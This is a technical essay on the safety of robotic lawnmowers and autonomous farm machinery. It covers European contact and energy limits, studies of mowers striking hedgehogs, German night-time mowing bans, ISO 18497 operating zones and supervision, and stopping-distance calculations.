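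The lost-signal rule suits a boundary wire better than a camera. When a wire breaks, the mower loses the signal and can react. A camera with a smeared lens still delivers pictures, and the software may calculate the wrong position from them. Because the signal isn't lost, the 5-second stop doesn't begin. The mower would still break the rule against leaving its area, but a practical test with a clean lens on a bright day wouldn't reveal the problem.

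Cameras can also help a mower meet the contact limits. A3 allows an additional non-contact sensor to slow the mower before impact so that it stays within the force limit, provided that the sensor responds to a standard cylinder. The clause includes no test of whether the software can tell a child from a shrub, but such a test is hardly necessary as long as the mower still has a bumper to handle whatever the camera misses.

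### The draft that drops the energy limit

The draft fourth amendment, A4, would weaken that arrangement. The text, in SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2023), keeps the force limits but has no 5-joule limit. It adopts the obstruction-sensor clause from the IEC's 2021 amendment, which also has no energy limit. A heavy mower can therefore already travel faster under the international text than under the current European one.

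CENELEC took comments on the draft of A4 until October 2023, but the German edition of the draft, VDE's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2025), came out only in December 2025. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/FprA4:2026* (2026) shows that the draft went to its final vote on 16 January 2026, with publication planned for 16 July, but still gives its status as "Not Published". The Czech database, updated in September, doesn't list A4 among the amendments either, so the 5-joule limit still seems to apply in Europe.

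There is a reasonable case for dropping the energy limit. Injury depends more directly on force than on energy, and a heavy mower with a soft bumper can hit with less force than a light one with a hard shell. The energy limit holds a 90 kg machine to 0.33 metres per second however good its bumper is.

The great advantage of the energy limit is that it doesn't depend on a working bumper or sensor. A mower limited to 5 joules stays within that limit even if its collision sensor sticks, as could happen in the Honda mowers that OPSS recalled. A 90 kg mower moving at 1 metre per second has 45 joules. A simple springy bumper would have to compress by about 34 cm to keep the force of that impact to 260 newtons, so the designer would almost certainly rely on a sensor to slow the machine first. In the terms of ISO 12100, the designer would be using a safeguard in place of an inherently safe design.

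Larger mowers are probably coming. The IEC is preparing a replacement for the whole standard. The draft, *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), has reached the voting stage and covers machines of up to 250 volts, compared with the present limit of 75 volts.

Draft A4 and the IEC's 2021 amendment also let a non-contact sensor replace the bumper. To qualify, the mower must never touch a small cylinder that testers stand in its path. This requirement is sensible if the sensor detects everything else as well as it detects the cylinder, but the test doesn't measure how hard the mower would hit a child that the sensor missed.

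## Hedgehogs and other animals in the machine's path

The tests in the mower standard are meant to protect people, so they use artificial feet and fingers. Animals are bystanders too, and people cannot warn them when a mower will run. Most of the evidence about them concerns the European hedgehog, whose numbers are falling in several western European countries. German law protects hedgehogs from capture, injury and killing.

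Hedgehogs are hard for a bumper to detect because they are low and light. A newly independent young hedgehog weighs less than 400 g and is about 7 cm tall. A steady push of about 4 newtons, roughly equal to its weight, will slide it across the grass. The standard limits how hard a mower may push, but it would allow a bumper that needs 50 newtons to trip. A hedgehog would probably slide in front of such a bumper or end up underneath it.

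Hedgehogs are active at night, when few people are watching the lawn. According to Berger's *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (2023), German noise rules ban most powered garden tools at night and on Sundays, but robotic mowers are usually quiet enough to be exempt.

### Live hedgehogs and a mower without blades

In the experiment in *Facing Danger*, hedgehogs curled up in only one of 100 encounters with a mower. Yet the usual explanation of the danger is that they curl up when they should run, as in the city of Mainz's notice *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026).

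Sophie Lund Rasmussen, a hedgehog researcher at the University of Oxford, and colleagues tested how 50 rescued hedgehogs that were ready for release reacted to a Husqvarna mower. Each hedgehog met the mower twice. The researchers removed the blades and stopped the mower half a metre from the animal, or one metre for the first ten. In 43 encounters the hedgehog stood still with its head tucked in, and in 15 it ran away. The animals were more cautious the second time, so they may learn from a harmless encounter.

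A handler had placed every hedgehog in the head-tucked position at the start, so many of the 43 hadn't moved. The mower stopped while it was still 1.3 seconds away, and some animals might have curled up or fled in those 1.3 seconds. Even so, most hedgehogs seem to stay where they are. They could often escape by running, since a hedgehog can cover 50 metres a minute, while Husqvarna's mowers had top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute in 2021.

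### Collisions with dead hedgehogs

To find out what happens when the mower doesn't stop, Rasmussen and colleagues had already run 18 models at 70 dead hedgehogs from rescue centres. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* describes the 216 tests. The carcasses came in four weight classes, and the researchers placed each one in three positions. The mower usually started three metres away, so that it reached the hedgehog at full speed with its blades spinning. The researchers graded the results as follows:

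- 0: the mower turned away without touching the hedgehog;
- 1: it nudged the hedgehog and turned away;
- 2: it flipped or partly lifted the hedgehog and turned away, without the blades touching it;
- 3: it drove onto the hedgehog, but the blades did not break the skin;
- 4: the blades injured the hedgehog, with wounds ranging from a small puncture to decapitation;
- A: it drove over a hedgehog of less than 200 g that lay too low for the blades to reach.

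No mower scored a 0, not even the models with ultrasonic sensors or the one with a camera. Excluding the A results, a quarter of the tests (45 of 180) ended in a 4.

The models differed widely. The Honda Miimo HRM 3000 injured the carcass in eight of nine tests, while the Gardena Sileno Life did so in none of ten. Ten tests is a small sample, however, and a mower that injured one hedgehog in five would still have about an 11% chance of injuring none in ten tests.

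The researchers report that no mower detected the smallest hedgehogs (under 200 g). The blades passed over these animals in 36 of 54 tests. These results may understate the danger, because the researchers set every mower to its highest cutting height to spare the lawn. An owner who likes short grass would set the blades lower, closer to the animal.

Mowers with fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 tests, compared with 18 of 130 for those with pivoting blades. Mowers with a skid plate, which shields the blades from hard objects, injured one carcass in 38 tests. Front-wheel drive also seemed to help, but all the front-wheel-drive models had pivoting blades, so the drive itself may have made no difference.

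In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models, some of them for the second time. They used carcasses of 250 to 600 g in six positions, most of which they had seen in live hedgehogs. One mower, either Husqvarna's Nera or its 305, turned away before touching the carcass. When they repeated the test, the same model drove onto the carcass. They suspect it had detected something larger the first time, such as their camera.

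Seven of the 19 models had ultrasonic or radar sensors, but none had a camera, so the study can't show how well current mowers with cameras avoid hedgehogs. All the collision tests also took place in daylight. Lighting could greatly affect how well a camera detects an animal, though it has little effect on a bumper.

Models new to the tests generally did less harm than the earlier ones. The second study did not confirm that pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive reduced injuries. However, only two of its models had fixed blades, so it could easily have missed a real effect of blade type. Husqvarna hosted most of the tests at its headquarters, and only Husqvarna and STIHL supplied mowers when the researchers asked manufacturers for them.

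A hedgehog's height predicted injury better than its weight or circumference. The risk increased up to a height of about 7 cm and then fell, probably because very low animals fit under the blades and tall ones trip the sensors that stop the mower.

### The proposed crash-test dummy

Rasmussen and colleagues used these results to design a standard test with dummies that manufacturers could 3D-print. The smaller dummy would weigh less than 400 g and be 7 cm tall, the height at which the risk peaked. The larger would weigh more than 600 g and be at least 10 cm tall. Testers would run the mower at each dummy 60 times, with 20 runs head-on and 20 with the dummy turned to each side.

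A mower could carry a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if every result was a 0, 1 or 2. It would fail if any result was a 4.

A mower that injured 5% of hedgehogs of one size would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test's 60 runs without a 4, while one that injured 1% would have a 55% chance. The label would therefore exclude most dangerous mowers, but some labelled mowers would still occasionally injure a hedgehog.

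The dummy under development in 2023 had no head, and its front and back were identical. That is adequate for testing a bumper, since similar results from frozen and thawed carcasses suggest that the dummy needn't copy a hedgehog's body exactly, although only 12 tests used frozen carcasses. The dummy may be a poor test of a camera, because software that recognises live hedgehogs could miss a headless plastic one, and a manufacturer could also train the software to recognise the dummy.

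The researchers wanted CENELEC to add the test to the mower standard. According to a 2026 paper in the Bundestag, the German parliament, Germany still had no standardised test to help buyers choose a hedgehog-safe mower. European standards apply in Germany, so CENELEC had presumably not adopted one by then.

### Injured hedgehogs in Germany

Anne Berger of the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin collected cases from hedgehog carers through a Facebook group to learn about injuries in real gardens. Over 16 months, 71 carers reported 370 hedgehogs with cuts. Vets or carers put down 115 and another 60 died, together 47% of the total and 59% of those whose fate Berger knew. At least 60% of the 370 had been injured more than 12 hours before anyone found them.

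The collection shows that such injuries are not rare, but it can't show how common they are because many large rescue centres were too busy to take part and nobody knows how many injured animals die unseen. The number of hedgehogs in Germany is also unknown, so Berger could not estimate the effect on the population.

It is also unclear how many of these injuries robotic mowers caused. A photograph of a cut doesn't show whether a robotic mower or a string trimmer made it. Berger therefore compared how many injured hedgehogs were found on each day of the week. Robotic mowers are the only powered garden tools that Germans may use on Sundays, so an excess of injured hedgehogs on that day would suggest that the mowers were responsible. People found more at weekends, but the differences between days were not statistically significant for either fresh wounds (p = 0.27) or older ones (p = 0.89).

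Berger argues that robotic mowers probably caused many of the injuries anyway, because if other tools were mainly to blame, there should have been fewer cases on Sundays. The argument is reasonable but weak. People spend more time in their gardens at weekends and so find more hedgehogs, and an animal found on Sunday morning may have been injured by a trimmer on Saturday afternoon. Also, 8.6% of the cases came from January to March, when few people mow their lawns, so other tools probably caused at least some of those.

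Rescue centres often combine injuries from different possible causes in their figures. In PETBOOK's *Shocking Images* (2026), one German centre reports 32 hedgehogs with cuts between January and early May 2026, but the figure covers both robotic mowers and edge trimmers.

### Night-time bans

The most common official response in Germany is to ban robotic mowing at night. Cologne was the first city to do so, in October 2024. Braunschweig's city administration lists Leipzig, Göttingen, Augsburg, Dortmund, Düsseldorf, Erfurt and Mainz among the many places that followed. The bans in Mainz and Aachen run from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise.

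In 2026, further bans took effect in the district of Regensburg on 23 May (Regensburger Nachrichten, 2026) and in Freiburg on 28 July (Stadt Freiburg, *Nächtliches Fahrverbot von Mährobotern*). The district of Kassel announced a ban in July (ntv, *Schutz für Igel*, 2026), and Stadt Aachen announced one for the whole Aachen region from 1 September (*Igelschutz*, 2026).

Other places have only proposals or advice. Braunschweig's council voted in June to ask the city's conservation authority for a ban (Stadt Braunschweig, *Einführung eines Nachtfahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz des Europäischen Igels*, 2026). In September, the district of Ludwigsburg asked owners to switch their mowers off at night (Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung, *Landratsamt Ludwigsburg*, 2026). The Brandenburg town of Beeskow has no ban because it was unclear which authority could issue one (MOZ, *Tierschutz in Brandenburg*).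 Politicians in the Swiss cities of Bern and Biel have also proposed bans (Schuler, *Nachtfahrverbot für Mähroboter*, 2026).

A national rule would settle such disputes over authority. The German city of Karlsruhe reports that the association of German cities called for one in January 2026, and that the federal government had not pursued an earlier draft.

A night-time ban keeps mowers away from hedgehogs that are out at night, even if the mowers can't detect them at all. Owners can easily comply by setting a timer to mow during the day. The ban doesn't protect every hedgehog, because some are active in daylight, especially weak ones and mothers with young.

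There is little direct evidence that the bans work. Cologne told Karlsruhe, which had asked about its experience, that it had no reported violations. That could mean that everyone complies, or that nobody reports violations because the machines are quiet and hidden from neighbours. Stadt Bayreuth (2025) said in its order that it had no figures on local injuries but assumed that they occurred regularly. To measure the effect of a ban, rescue centres would have to record injuries in the same way before and after it.

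Schuler reports that Bavaria's governing parties, the CSU and Free Voters, called a statewide ban "symbolic politics". They argued that it would be hard to enforce and preferred public information and better mowers. Enforcement is difficult, but many owners would probably obey a simple rule anyway. A more serious drawback is that a ban moves mowing into the hours when children are awake.

### Cameras, infrared sensors and the manufacturers' replies

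STIHL told Schuler that it had reduced the risk of injury in its newer mowers and that by default they do not mow at night. This default is useful because many owners never change it. The carcass tests give some support to STIHL's claim about injury. The iMOW 7 caused few or no injuries, while the older fixed-blade iMOW 422PC had caused injuries in eight of ten tests in 2020.

Other manufacturers promise mowers that detect the animal before contact. Anthbot showed a mower with infrared animal detection at the IFA electronics fair in September 2026. TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* describes the demonstration, which took place on artificial grass without any cutting and focused mainly on the mower's edge trimmer. It does not show that the sensor works on a hedgehog in long, wet grass. If the sensor relies on body heat, it will also be of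 little use for detecting toads, which are about as warm as their surroundings.

Public authorities disagree about how good the technology is. The Bundestag paper cites recent tests in which new models avoided obstacles much better, especially models that combined cameras with laser sensors. Gemeinde Binningen's *Mähroboter* (2026), advice from a Swiss municipality, recommends mowers whose cameras and AI can recognise young animals. Stadt Aachen justified its ban by saying that current systems do not detect hedgehogs reliably.

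Both views could be right, since a mower can be much better than its predecessors and still fail to detect too many hedgehogs. But Rasmussen's studies included only one camera mower, from 2020, so they are weak evidence against 2026 cameras. Manufacturers could resolve this by publishing night-time results for hedgehogs of different sizes, including how often the mower failed to detect one. Until they do, mowing only by day is the safer choice.

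### Other animals and children

Rasmussen's collision tests used only hedgehogs, though the researchers also advise owners to check the lawn for young hares, fledglings and amphibians. A cat or dog is taller and can usually walk away, though a sleeping pet's tail or paw may be as low as a hedgehog. Farm mowers pose a similar problem for young fawns, which lie still in tall grass as the mower approaches. A person or machine has to find the fawn first, for instance with a thermal camera.

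The hedgehog tests show that a safeguard that works for the bodies its designers had in mind can fail for a lighter or lower one. How well the bumper, lift sensor and housing work depends on the size and weight of whatever the mower hits. But some models injured few or no hedgehogs even though they could not detect them without contact, so good mechanical design can protect an animal that the mower cannot recognise.

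The injury rates do not apply to children. A two-year-old weighs about 12 kg, 30 times as much as a small hedgehog, and is far more likely to trip a bumper than to slide along in front of it. Manufacturers also have to test their mowers with models of children's feet. A child's hand lying flat on the grass is the closest comparison to a hedgehog and is even lower than a young one, but it is attached to an arm, so it doesn't slide away in the same way, and the child may pull it back or push it further in. Stiftung Warentest's tests with artificial arms are much better evidence of the danger to hands.

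A good result with hedgehogs also does not show that a mower is safe for children. The researchers always placed the hedgehog in front of the middle of the mower, but a child can reach in from the side.

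## Operating zones and human supervision on farms

Unlike some robotic mowers, a tractor is too heavy to bump into people without hurting them. Farms therefore have to keep driverless machines and people apart, or have someone watching who can stop the machine in time. ISO 18497, the international standard for automated farm machinery, deals with separation mainly by keeping the machine inside a boundary, which does little to protect people who walk into that area.

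### From one standard to four parts

The first edition, which ISO published in 2018, covered "highly automated" machines during field work. It excluded forestry, public roads and any machinery used for farmyard or barn work. In July 2024 ISO replaced it with four parts:

- Part 1 sets out design principles for the whole machine and defines the vocabulary.
- Part 2 covers ISO's principles for obstacle protective systems, which keep a machine from striking a person or object.
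- Part 3 covers autonomous operating zones.
- Part 4 covers verification and validation.

The standard no longer excludes farmyards, so it now covers autonomous feed mixers, which the 2018 edition left out. This is an improvement because farm children are more likely to be in the yard than in a wheat field.

The standard still excludes public roads, so it doesn't cover an autonomous tractor crossing a lane between two fields. The simplest solution is for someone to climb in and drive the tractor across.

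ISO's Part 1 excludes machines built before its publication and, less obviously, systems applied to tractors that were already in use by then. Read literally, the second exclusion leaves out a self-driving kit that a farmer fits in 2026 to a 2015 tractor, even though the kit could be as dangerous as a factory-built system and the old tractor's brakes may be worse.

### What counts as autonomous

Part 1 builds its definitions on two modes. In manual mode an operator controls the machine's functions, directly or through automation. In autonomous mode the machine performs its tasks without "operator interaction". The three main terms describe how a machine combines these modes over its operating cycle, which is the complete set of tasks in a job:

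- **Partially automated:** some functions are automated, but the machine works in manual mode throughout.
- **Semi-autonomous:** automated functions work in autonomous mode for part of the cycle, and an operator completes other tasks in manual mode.
- **Autonomous:** automated functions work in autonomous mode for the whole cycle.

ISO illustrates the difference between partial automation and autonomy with the height of an implement above the ground. In a partially automated system, the operator sets the height and the system holds it. An autonomous system does both.

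According to notes to the definitions, none of these terms is "a level or a category of a machine". For example, a tractor could set the height of its cultivator autonomously while a driver steers. So a farmer whose dealer calls a tractor autonomous would need to ask which functions the word refers to.

Operator interaction includes starting or stopping a function and giving the machine information to handle an exception, but not setting it up or programming it beforehand. Suppose a tractor stops in front of a dark shape and sends a picture to someone in an office, who replies that the shape is a bush. On a strict reading, that reply is operator interaction, so the tractor is semi-autonomous even though nobody is in the field.

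Learned controllers fit these definitions awkwardly. Part 1 defines "automatic" as following defined rules, and a note allows automatic functions to include artificial intelligence. A trained vision system carries out fixed calculations, but nobody wrote a rule for recognizing a crouching child. The note covers such software but does not specify how to check it.

### Why ISO rejected the driving levels

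SAE J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Car makers and regulators use it widely. ISO's Part 1 deliberately does not, according to its introduction, again because farm machines and their functions vary so much.

A driving level describes how much of the driving a system does, but much of the danger on a farm comes from the implement. A baler can pull in someone's arm while the tractor is standing still. A small weeding robot and a combine harvester with a 12-metre header could also have the same driving level, although the robot might bruise a person's shin and the combine could kill several people.

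The levels do have the advantage of making clear whether a person must be ready to take over the driving. ISO's three terms don't specify who must watch the machine, from where, or how quickly that person must be able to act, so a farmer can't tell from the word "semi-autonomous" whether it is safe to leave the machine unattended.

### Principles without numbers

A laboratory can measure whether a robotic mower stays within its force limits, but ISO 18497 gives only principles. Where no type C standard fills in the details, the manufacturer has to rely on its own risk assessment.

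ISO 18497 gives the manufacturer a lot of discretion, because its principles do not apply to a hazard if the manufacturer's own assessment concludes that the hazard is not significant. A careless manufacturer saves money by reaching that conclusion without good evidence.

In the 2018 European edition, an annex to ISO's text explained that a manufacturer also had to comply with a machine-specific standard before authorities would presume that the whole machine met EU law. The 2024 edition of Part 1 instead has a table showing which legal requirements it covers. These include requirements for starting, the reliability of control systems, and warnings, but not for stopping, and none of the requirements for machines that apply pesticides. The maker of an autonomous orchard sprayer will therefore need other standards, or its own evidence, to address many of the machine's hazards.

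Safety standards have good reason to start with principles rather than fixed numbers. A stopping distance that suits a large tractor would be unsuitable for a 50 kg weeding robot, and fixed numbers could tie the standard to the sensors available in 2024. But principles alone make it hard for a buyer to compare two machines, since both manufacturers can claim to follow ISO 18497 while accepting very different risks.

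### The boundary of the operating zone

ISO's 2022 draft of Part 1 defines an autonomous operating zone as a designated area where machines operate in autonomous mode. It could be a whole field, a few rows of an orchard or a route through a barn. Its edge may be a physical boundary, such as a hedge, or a line on a digital map.

The published version of ISO's Part 3 covers systems that prevent "unintended excursions" across the boundary of a machine's operating zone. Its scope excludes the zone itself, including its location and type of boundary. A boundary system could therefore work as intended while keeping a tractor inside a zone that a farmer has drawn across the garden.

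Keeping the machine inside its operating zone is difficult. ISO's 2022 draft of Part 3 lists ways a system can fail to detect a physical boundary. Crops or dust may hide the edge, low sun may blind a camera, and a sensor designed to detect raised objects may miss a ditch. The draft also warns that a machine-learning model may misclassify a boundary because its training did not cover enough real conditions, or because it fits its training examples too closely.

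A boundary on a map avoids some of these problems because the machine doesn't have to see it, but the machine does have to know its own position. Satellite signals can bounce off nearby surfaces and give a false position, and a misaligned sensor can make the machine misjudge the direction it is facing. The draft treats buried wires and virtual fences separately from cameras and lidar for this reason, but requires manufacturers to prevent missed and late detection in both cases.

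Taken literally, "prevention" would require manufacturers to rule out every error on the list, which none can do. The draft also requires "adequate detection performance", meaning enough to achieve the risk reduction specified in the manufacturer's own assessment. It sets no general limit on how often a machine may miss the boundary.

The margin a machine needs to stop before a virtual boundary is easy to underestimate. If a tractor approaches the boundary at 3 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 1.5 metres before braking and 2.25 metres while braking. A position error of half a metre brings the necessary margin to 4.25 metres.

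The boundary system must calculate from the outermost part of the implement, because a 12-metre cultivator extends 6 metres to each side of the tractor's centre line and can swing outwards when the tractor turns at the end of a row. The draft requires manufacturers to stop operators from choosing settings outside the permitted range. This would not prevent an operator from attaching a 12-metre cultivator and leaving the width set to 6 metres, if both widths are within the permitted range.

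### When someone walks in

In a factory, opening the gate to a robot's enclosure can cut the power to its motors. Fields rarely have a similar safeguard. A square 20-hectare field has a perimeter of about 1.8 kilometres, and sensors along its full length would also have to ignore deer, dogs and blowing branches.

The published Part 3 has sections on boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring and faults, but none specifically on people entering the operating zone. A walker who climbs the gate may therefore cause no reaction until the machine's obstacle protective system detects them.

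The 2022 draft of Part 1 describes two zones for this stage. The hazard zone is where a person could be injured. It lies within a larger warning zone, where a person might enter the hazard zone if nothing changes. A tractor might slow down and sound a horn when someone is in the warning zone, and stop before they reach the hazard zone. Both zones have to move with the machine and grow as it speeds up.

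Part 1 has separate sections on start-up and on visual and audible alarms for semi-autonomous and autonomous machines. An alarm before the machine moves helps a mechanic clearing a blockage or a worker resting in the shade of a trailer, but it is much less useful for a toddler. In the Facebook survey of riding mower accidents, many of the injured children had run towards the machine because they wanted a ride, so a flashing light could attract a child as easily as scare one away.

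Start-up is also when a person is most likely to be very close to the machine, perhaps behind a wheel or under the implement, where a forward-facing sensor cannot detect them. Having someone walk around the tractor before starting it would be a better safeguard than a louder horn.

### A footpath, a farmyard and an orchard

If a public footpath crosses the middle of a field, the farmer could exclude the path and a 5-metre strip on each side from the operating zone. For a path 1 metre wide and 300 metres long, this removes 3,300 square metres, about a third of a hectare. Someone would have to cultivate that area manually and drive the tractor across the path to reach the other half of the field. In ISO's terms, the operation would be semi-autonomous.

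The strip protects walkers who stay on the path if the boundary system works, but it doesn't protect a child who runs into the crop or a dog off its lead. A dog running at 10 metres per second crosses 5 metres in half a second. In tall maize, the tractor's sensors may not detect a child or dog until they are directly in front of the tractor. Excluding the path is still worthwhile because it keeps the tractor away from where people are most likely to be, but the tractor also needs an obstacle protective system that works throughout the field.

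The farmyard is harder to make safe because a feed mixer that drives past the back door of the house operates where children play. A boundary around the yard keeps the mixer off the road but doesn't separate it from the children. Low speed isn't enough protection either, because a one-tonne machine moving at 1 metre per second has 500 joules of kinetic energy, a hundred times the limit for a robotic mower in Europe.

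The farm can put the mixer's route behind gates, as a factory would, and prevent the mixer from moving unless they are shut. This works best inside a barn, which already has walls and doors. Where the route has to cross the open yard, an adult could accompany the mixer. Feeding only while the children are at school also helps, but it doesn't work during the holidays or protect children too young for school.

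In an orchard, the employer at least knows who the pickers are, and can train them and assign people and machines to different blocks. The employer can also require high-visibility vests, which would make a detector like Bell's useful.

Separating people and machines by block depends on accurate positioning of the robot. If rows are 4 metres apart, a position error of 4 metres could put it in the wrong row. Separation also fails when the robot carries fruit away from the pickers, because it has to drive up to them. The robot must then detect someone bending down behind a bin, and training the pickers will not protect a child whom one of them brings to work.

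### How much a supervisor can do in a few seconds

The usual answer to these problems is to have a person supervise the machine, but ISO's terms can mislead. In the 2022 draft, a "supervisory system" is part of the machine, and "situational awareness" refers to what the machine computes about itself and its surroundings. A manufacturer could therefore say a tractor has both even if nobody is watching it.

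Supervisors may sit in the cab, work elsewhere in the field or watch a screen many kilometres away. The time they need to respond depends on their attention, their view and any delay in the connection. The table uses illustrative delays to show how far a tractor moving at 3 metres per second would travel before stopping, if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

| Supervisor | Delay before braking | Total stopping distance |
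|---|---:|---:|
| In the cab, watching ahead | 1.5 seconds | 6.75 metres |
| Remote, watching the right screen | 2.5 seconds | 9.75 metres |
| In the field, busy with another job | 4 seconds | 14.25 metres |
| Remote, looking at another screen | 5 seconds | 17.25 metres |

If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the tractor has to start braking within about 2.6 seconds. An attentive person in the cab can react in time, but a remote supervisor can only just do so, and only if already looking at the right camera image.

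Remote supervision is attractive because one person can look after several machines, but dividing their attention makes a timely reaction less likely. Suppose a supervisor watches four tractors in turn, for five seconds each. When a child appears in front of one, there is a three in four chance that the supervisor is looking at another. An alert could draw attention to the right screen, but the machine must first detect something unusual. If it can do that, it should be able to brake without waiting for a person.

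A supervisor in the cab is better placed but will probably start looking at a phone after hundreds of uneventful passes across a field. A supervisor elsewhere in the field may see one side of the tractor well but not the other, especially if the tractor is raising dust.

People are much more useful for slower decisions. A remote supervisor can work out why a tractor has stopped, send someone to look, or cancel the job when a school group arrives at the farm. Restarting after a stop needs more care. If the tractor stopped for a child who then crawled behind a wheel, the front camera would show a clear path while the child was still in danger. Before restarting, the supervisor needs to see all around the machine and underneath the implement, or have someone check in person.

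### The remote link as a hazard

A remote connection can also create danger. A tractor whose safety depends on a remote supervisor has to stop when the connection fails. Mobile coverage on farms is often poor, so these stops could be frequent, and farmers would be tempted to bypass them.

Anyone who gains access to a connection that carries driving commands can control the machine. An intruder in a manufacturer's network may be able to reach every connected machine at once, rather than the single tractor they could tamper with at the farm. A mistaken command or a faulty software update could affect just as many machines.

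Manufacturers can limit the damage by restricting some remote commands more than others. Stopping a machine remotely should be easy, since an unnecessary halt usually only delays a tractor's work, but starting one should require much stricter checks. No remote command should be able to turn off the obstacle protective system or make the machine drive towards someone it has detected. These limits have to be built into the machine itself, because anyone who bypasses the phone app or the control room's software also bypasses any limits that exist only there.

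### California's operator rule

California's workplace safety regulations have been more cautious than ISO. They required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment whenever it was moving under its own power. They made an exception for furrow-guided machines traveling at up to 2 miles an hour, provided an operator was close by with a good view of the route and any workers.

The low speed makes that exception reasonable. At 2 miles an hour (0.9 metres per second), a machine with the same brakes as the tractor in the table could start braking almost 11 seconds after someone appeared 10 metres ahead and still stop in time. An operator walking nearby could well react within that time, and might even pull the person out of the way.

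In June 2022, California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a petition by Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, to allow driverless operation. Supporters of driverless tractors argue that the rule against them dates from a time when a machine without a driver was out of control, and that keeping drivers out of the cab protects them from rollovers, dust and pesticides. Labour representatives have objected that there is too little evidence that the machines are safe around farmworkers.

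These arguments are about different people. Taking the driver out of the cab removes the risks of sitting there, but it could increase the risk to a picker in the next row. The dispute would be easier to settle with a record of how many hours driverless tractors have worked near people and how often they failed to detect someone. The board could learn very little about the danger to pickers from hours worked in empty fields.

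A rule that requires a driver also has a safety drawback, because it keeps drivers in some of the most unpleasant jobs, such as spraying at night in a closed orchard with nobody else around. A rule that allowed driverless work only in places without other workers would avoid much of this drawback, but it would still depend on the farm keeping everyone out.

### The British and Australian codes

Codes of practice can cover what ISO 18497 leaves to the farm. In 2023, the British Standards Institution published BS 8646, a code for using autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture. Australia's 2021 code for field machinery with autonomous functions came from industry organisations, including Grain Producers Australia.

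Farmers need advice on use because they make many of the decisions that determine whether people are at risk. The manufacturer can't know that the village school uses a track behind the barn, or that pickers eat their lunch under the trees in row 12. Someone on the farm has to find this out before drawing the operating zone, and check again when the season or the work changes.

The right advice also depends on the country, because a procedure that is adequate for a tractor in one place could be reckless for the same tractor in another. An Australian grain paddock may be kilometres from the nearest house, so a locked gate and a few phone calls may be enough to keep people away. An English field may have a right of way through it that the farmer can't simply close.

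## Detecting a person and stopping in time

Someone will eventually walk into the operating zone of a driverless tractor, even on a farm with locked gates and clear boundaries. The obstacle protective system must detect that person and trigger a protective stop, an automatic halt of the dangerous motion, before the tractor reaches them. Detecting the person and stopping takes about 4 metres at 10 km/h on dry, level ground, which is well within the range of most sensors. It is much harder to detect every person at that distance, including a child sitting in tall grass, without also stopping for grass alone.

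### What ISO 18497-2 requires

ISO 18497-2 applies when a manufacturer relies on an obstacle protective system to reduce a significant hazard. The manufacturer has to prevent the system from failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting them too late, misclassifying them, or getting their position wrong.

The standard lists 18 typical causes of missed or late detection. Crops, dust and low sun can hide a person or a field boundary. On the machine, vibration can knock a sensor out of alignment, a cover can block its view, and other software running on the same processor can delay the result. Misclassification also includes false stops, such as when the machine treats grass it could drive through as an obstacle.

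ISO accepts that no sensor works perfectly in all conditions, and stresses that both the manufacturer and the operator must know the limitations. Telling a farmer that the tractor may not detect someone lying in a crop taller than 30 cm would be much more useful than a general warning to take care in poor visibility.

The standard has one annex on detection performance and another on warning and hazard zones, but both are informative, meaning they give guidance rather than requirements, so neither sets a binding limit on how often a system may miss a person.

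### Stopping distance

The distance a machine needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time, a is the deceleration and m is a safety margin. The reaction time runs from the moment a person comes within the sensor's range until the brakes take effect.

Suppose a tractor reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second), it travels 2.8 metres before braking and 1.3 metres while braking, or 4.1 metres in total with no safety margin. At 20 km/h it needs 10.7 metres to stop, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

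These figures assume the person stands still. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors around machinery, allows for people who approach the machine. Its basic formula multiplies an approach speed K by the time T the machine takes to stop, then adds an allowance for how far someone can reach past the sensor. For a walking person, K is 1.6 metres per second. The formula suits a factory machine that stays in one place, but for a tractor, the designer has to add the distance the person covers to the distance the tractor covers.

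The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 leaves out running, jumping and falling, which is a serious gap for a farm with children. The table includes a child running at 3 metres per second. It also assumes that wet grass halves the braking deceleration and that a 10% downhill slope reduces it by another 1 metre per second squared.

| Conditions | Distance at 10 km/h | Distance at 20 km/h |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dry, level ground | 4.1 m | 10.7 m |
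| Dry, level ground, adult walking towards the tractor | 7.1 m | 15.3 m |
| Dry, level ground, child running towards the tractor | 9.8 m | 19.3 m |
| Wet grass, level ground | 5.3 m | 15.8 m |
| Wet grass, 10% downhill slope | 10.5 m | 36.4 m |

If the child runs uphill towards a tractor coming down the wet slope at 10 km/h, the tractor has to detect the child from about 30 metres away. A designer who tests the brakes only on a dry farmyard could badly underestimate the range the sensors need.

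A longer sensor range doesn't help with a child who steps out of a maize row 2 metres ahead. At 10 km/h the tractor covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, before its brakes start to work. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 5.7 km/h or less. The tractor should therefore drive slowly wherever the crop can hide a person right beside its path, even when its sensors detect nobody.

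The speed at which a machine can safely drive depends on how far away it can reliably detect a person. Bell's detector for high-visibility vests missed nobody within 4 metres, but Bell's orchard platform could drive at 3 metres per second, and would need 4.5 metres to stop from that speed with the reaction time and braking assumed here. At 1.4 metres per second, the top speed at which it sprayed pollen, it would need only 1.7 metres.

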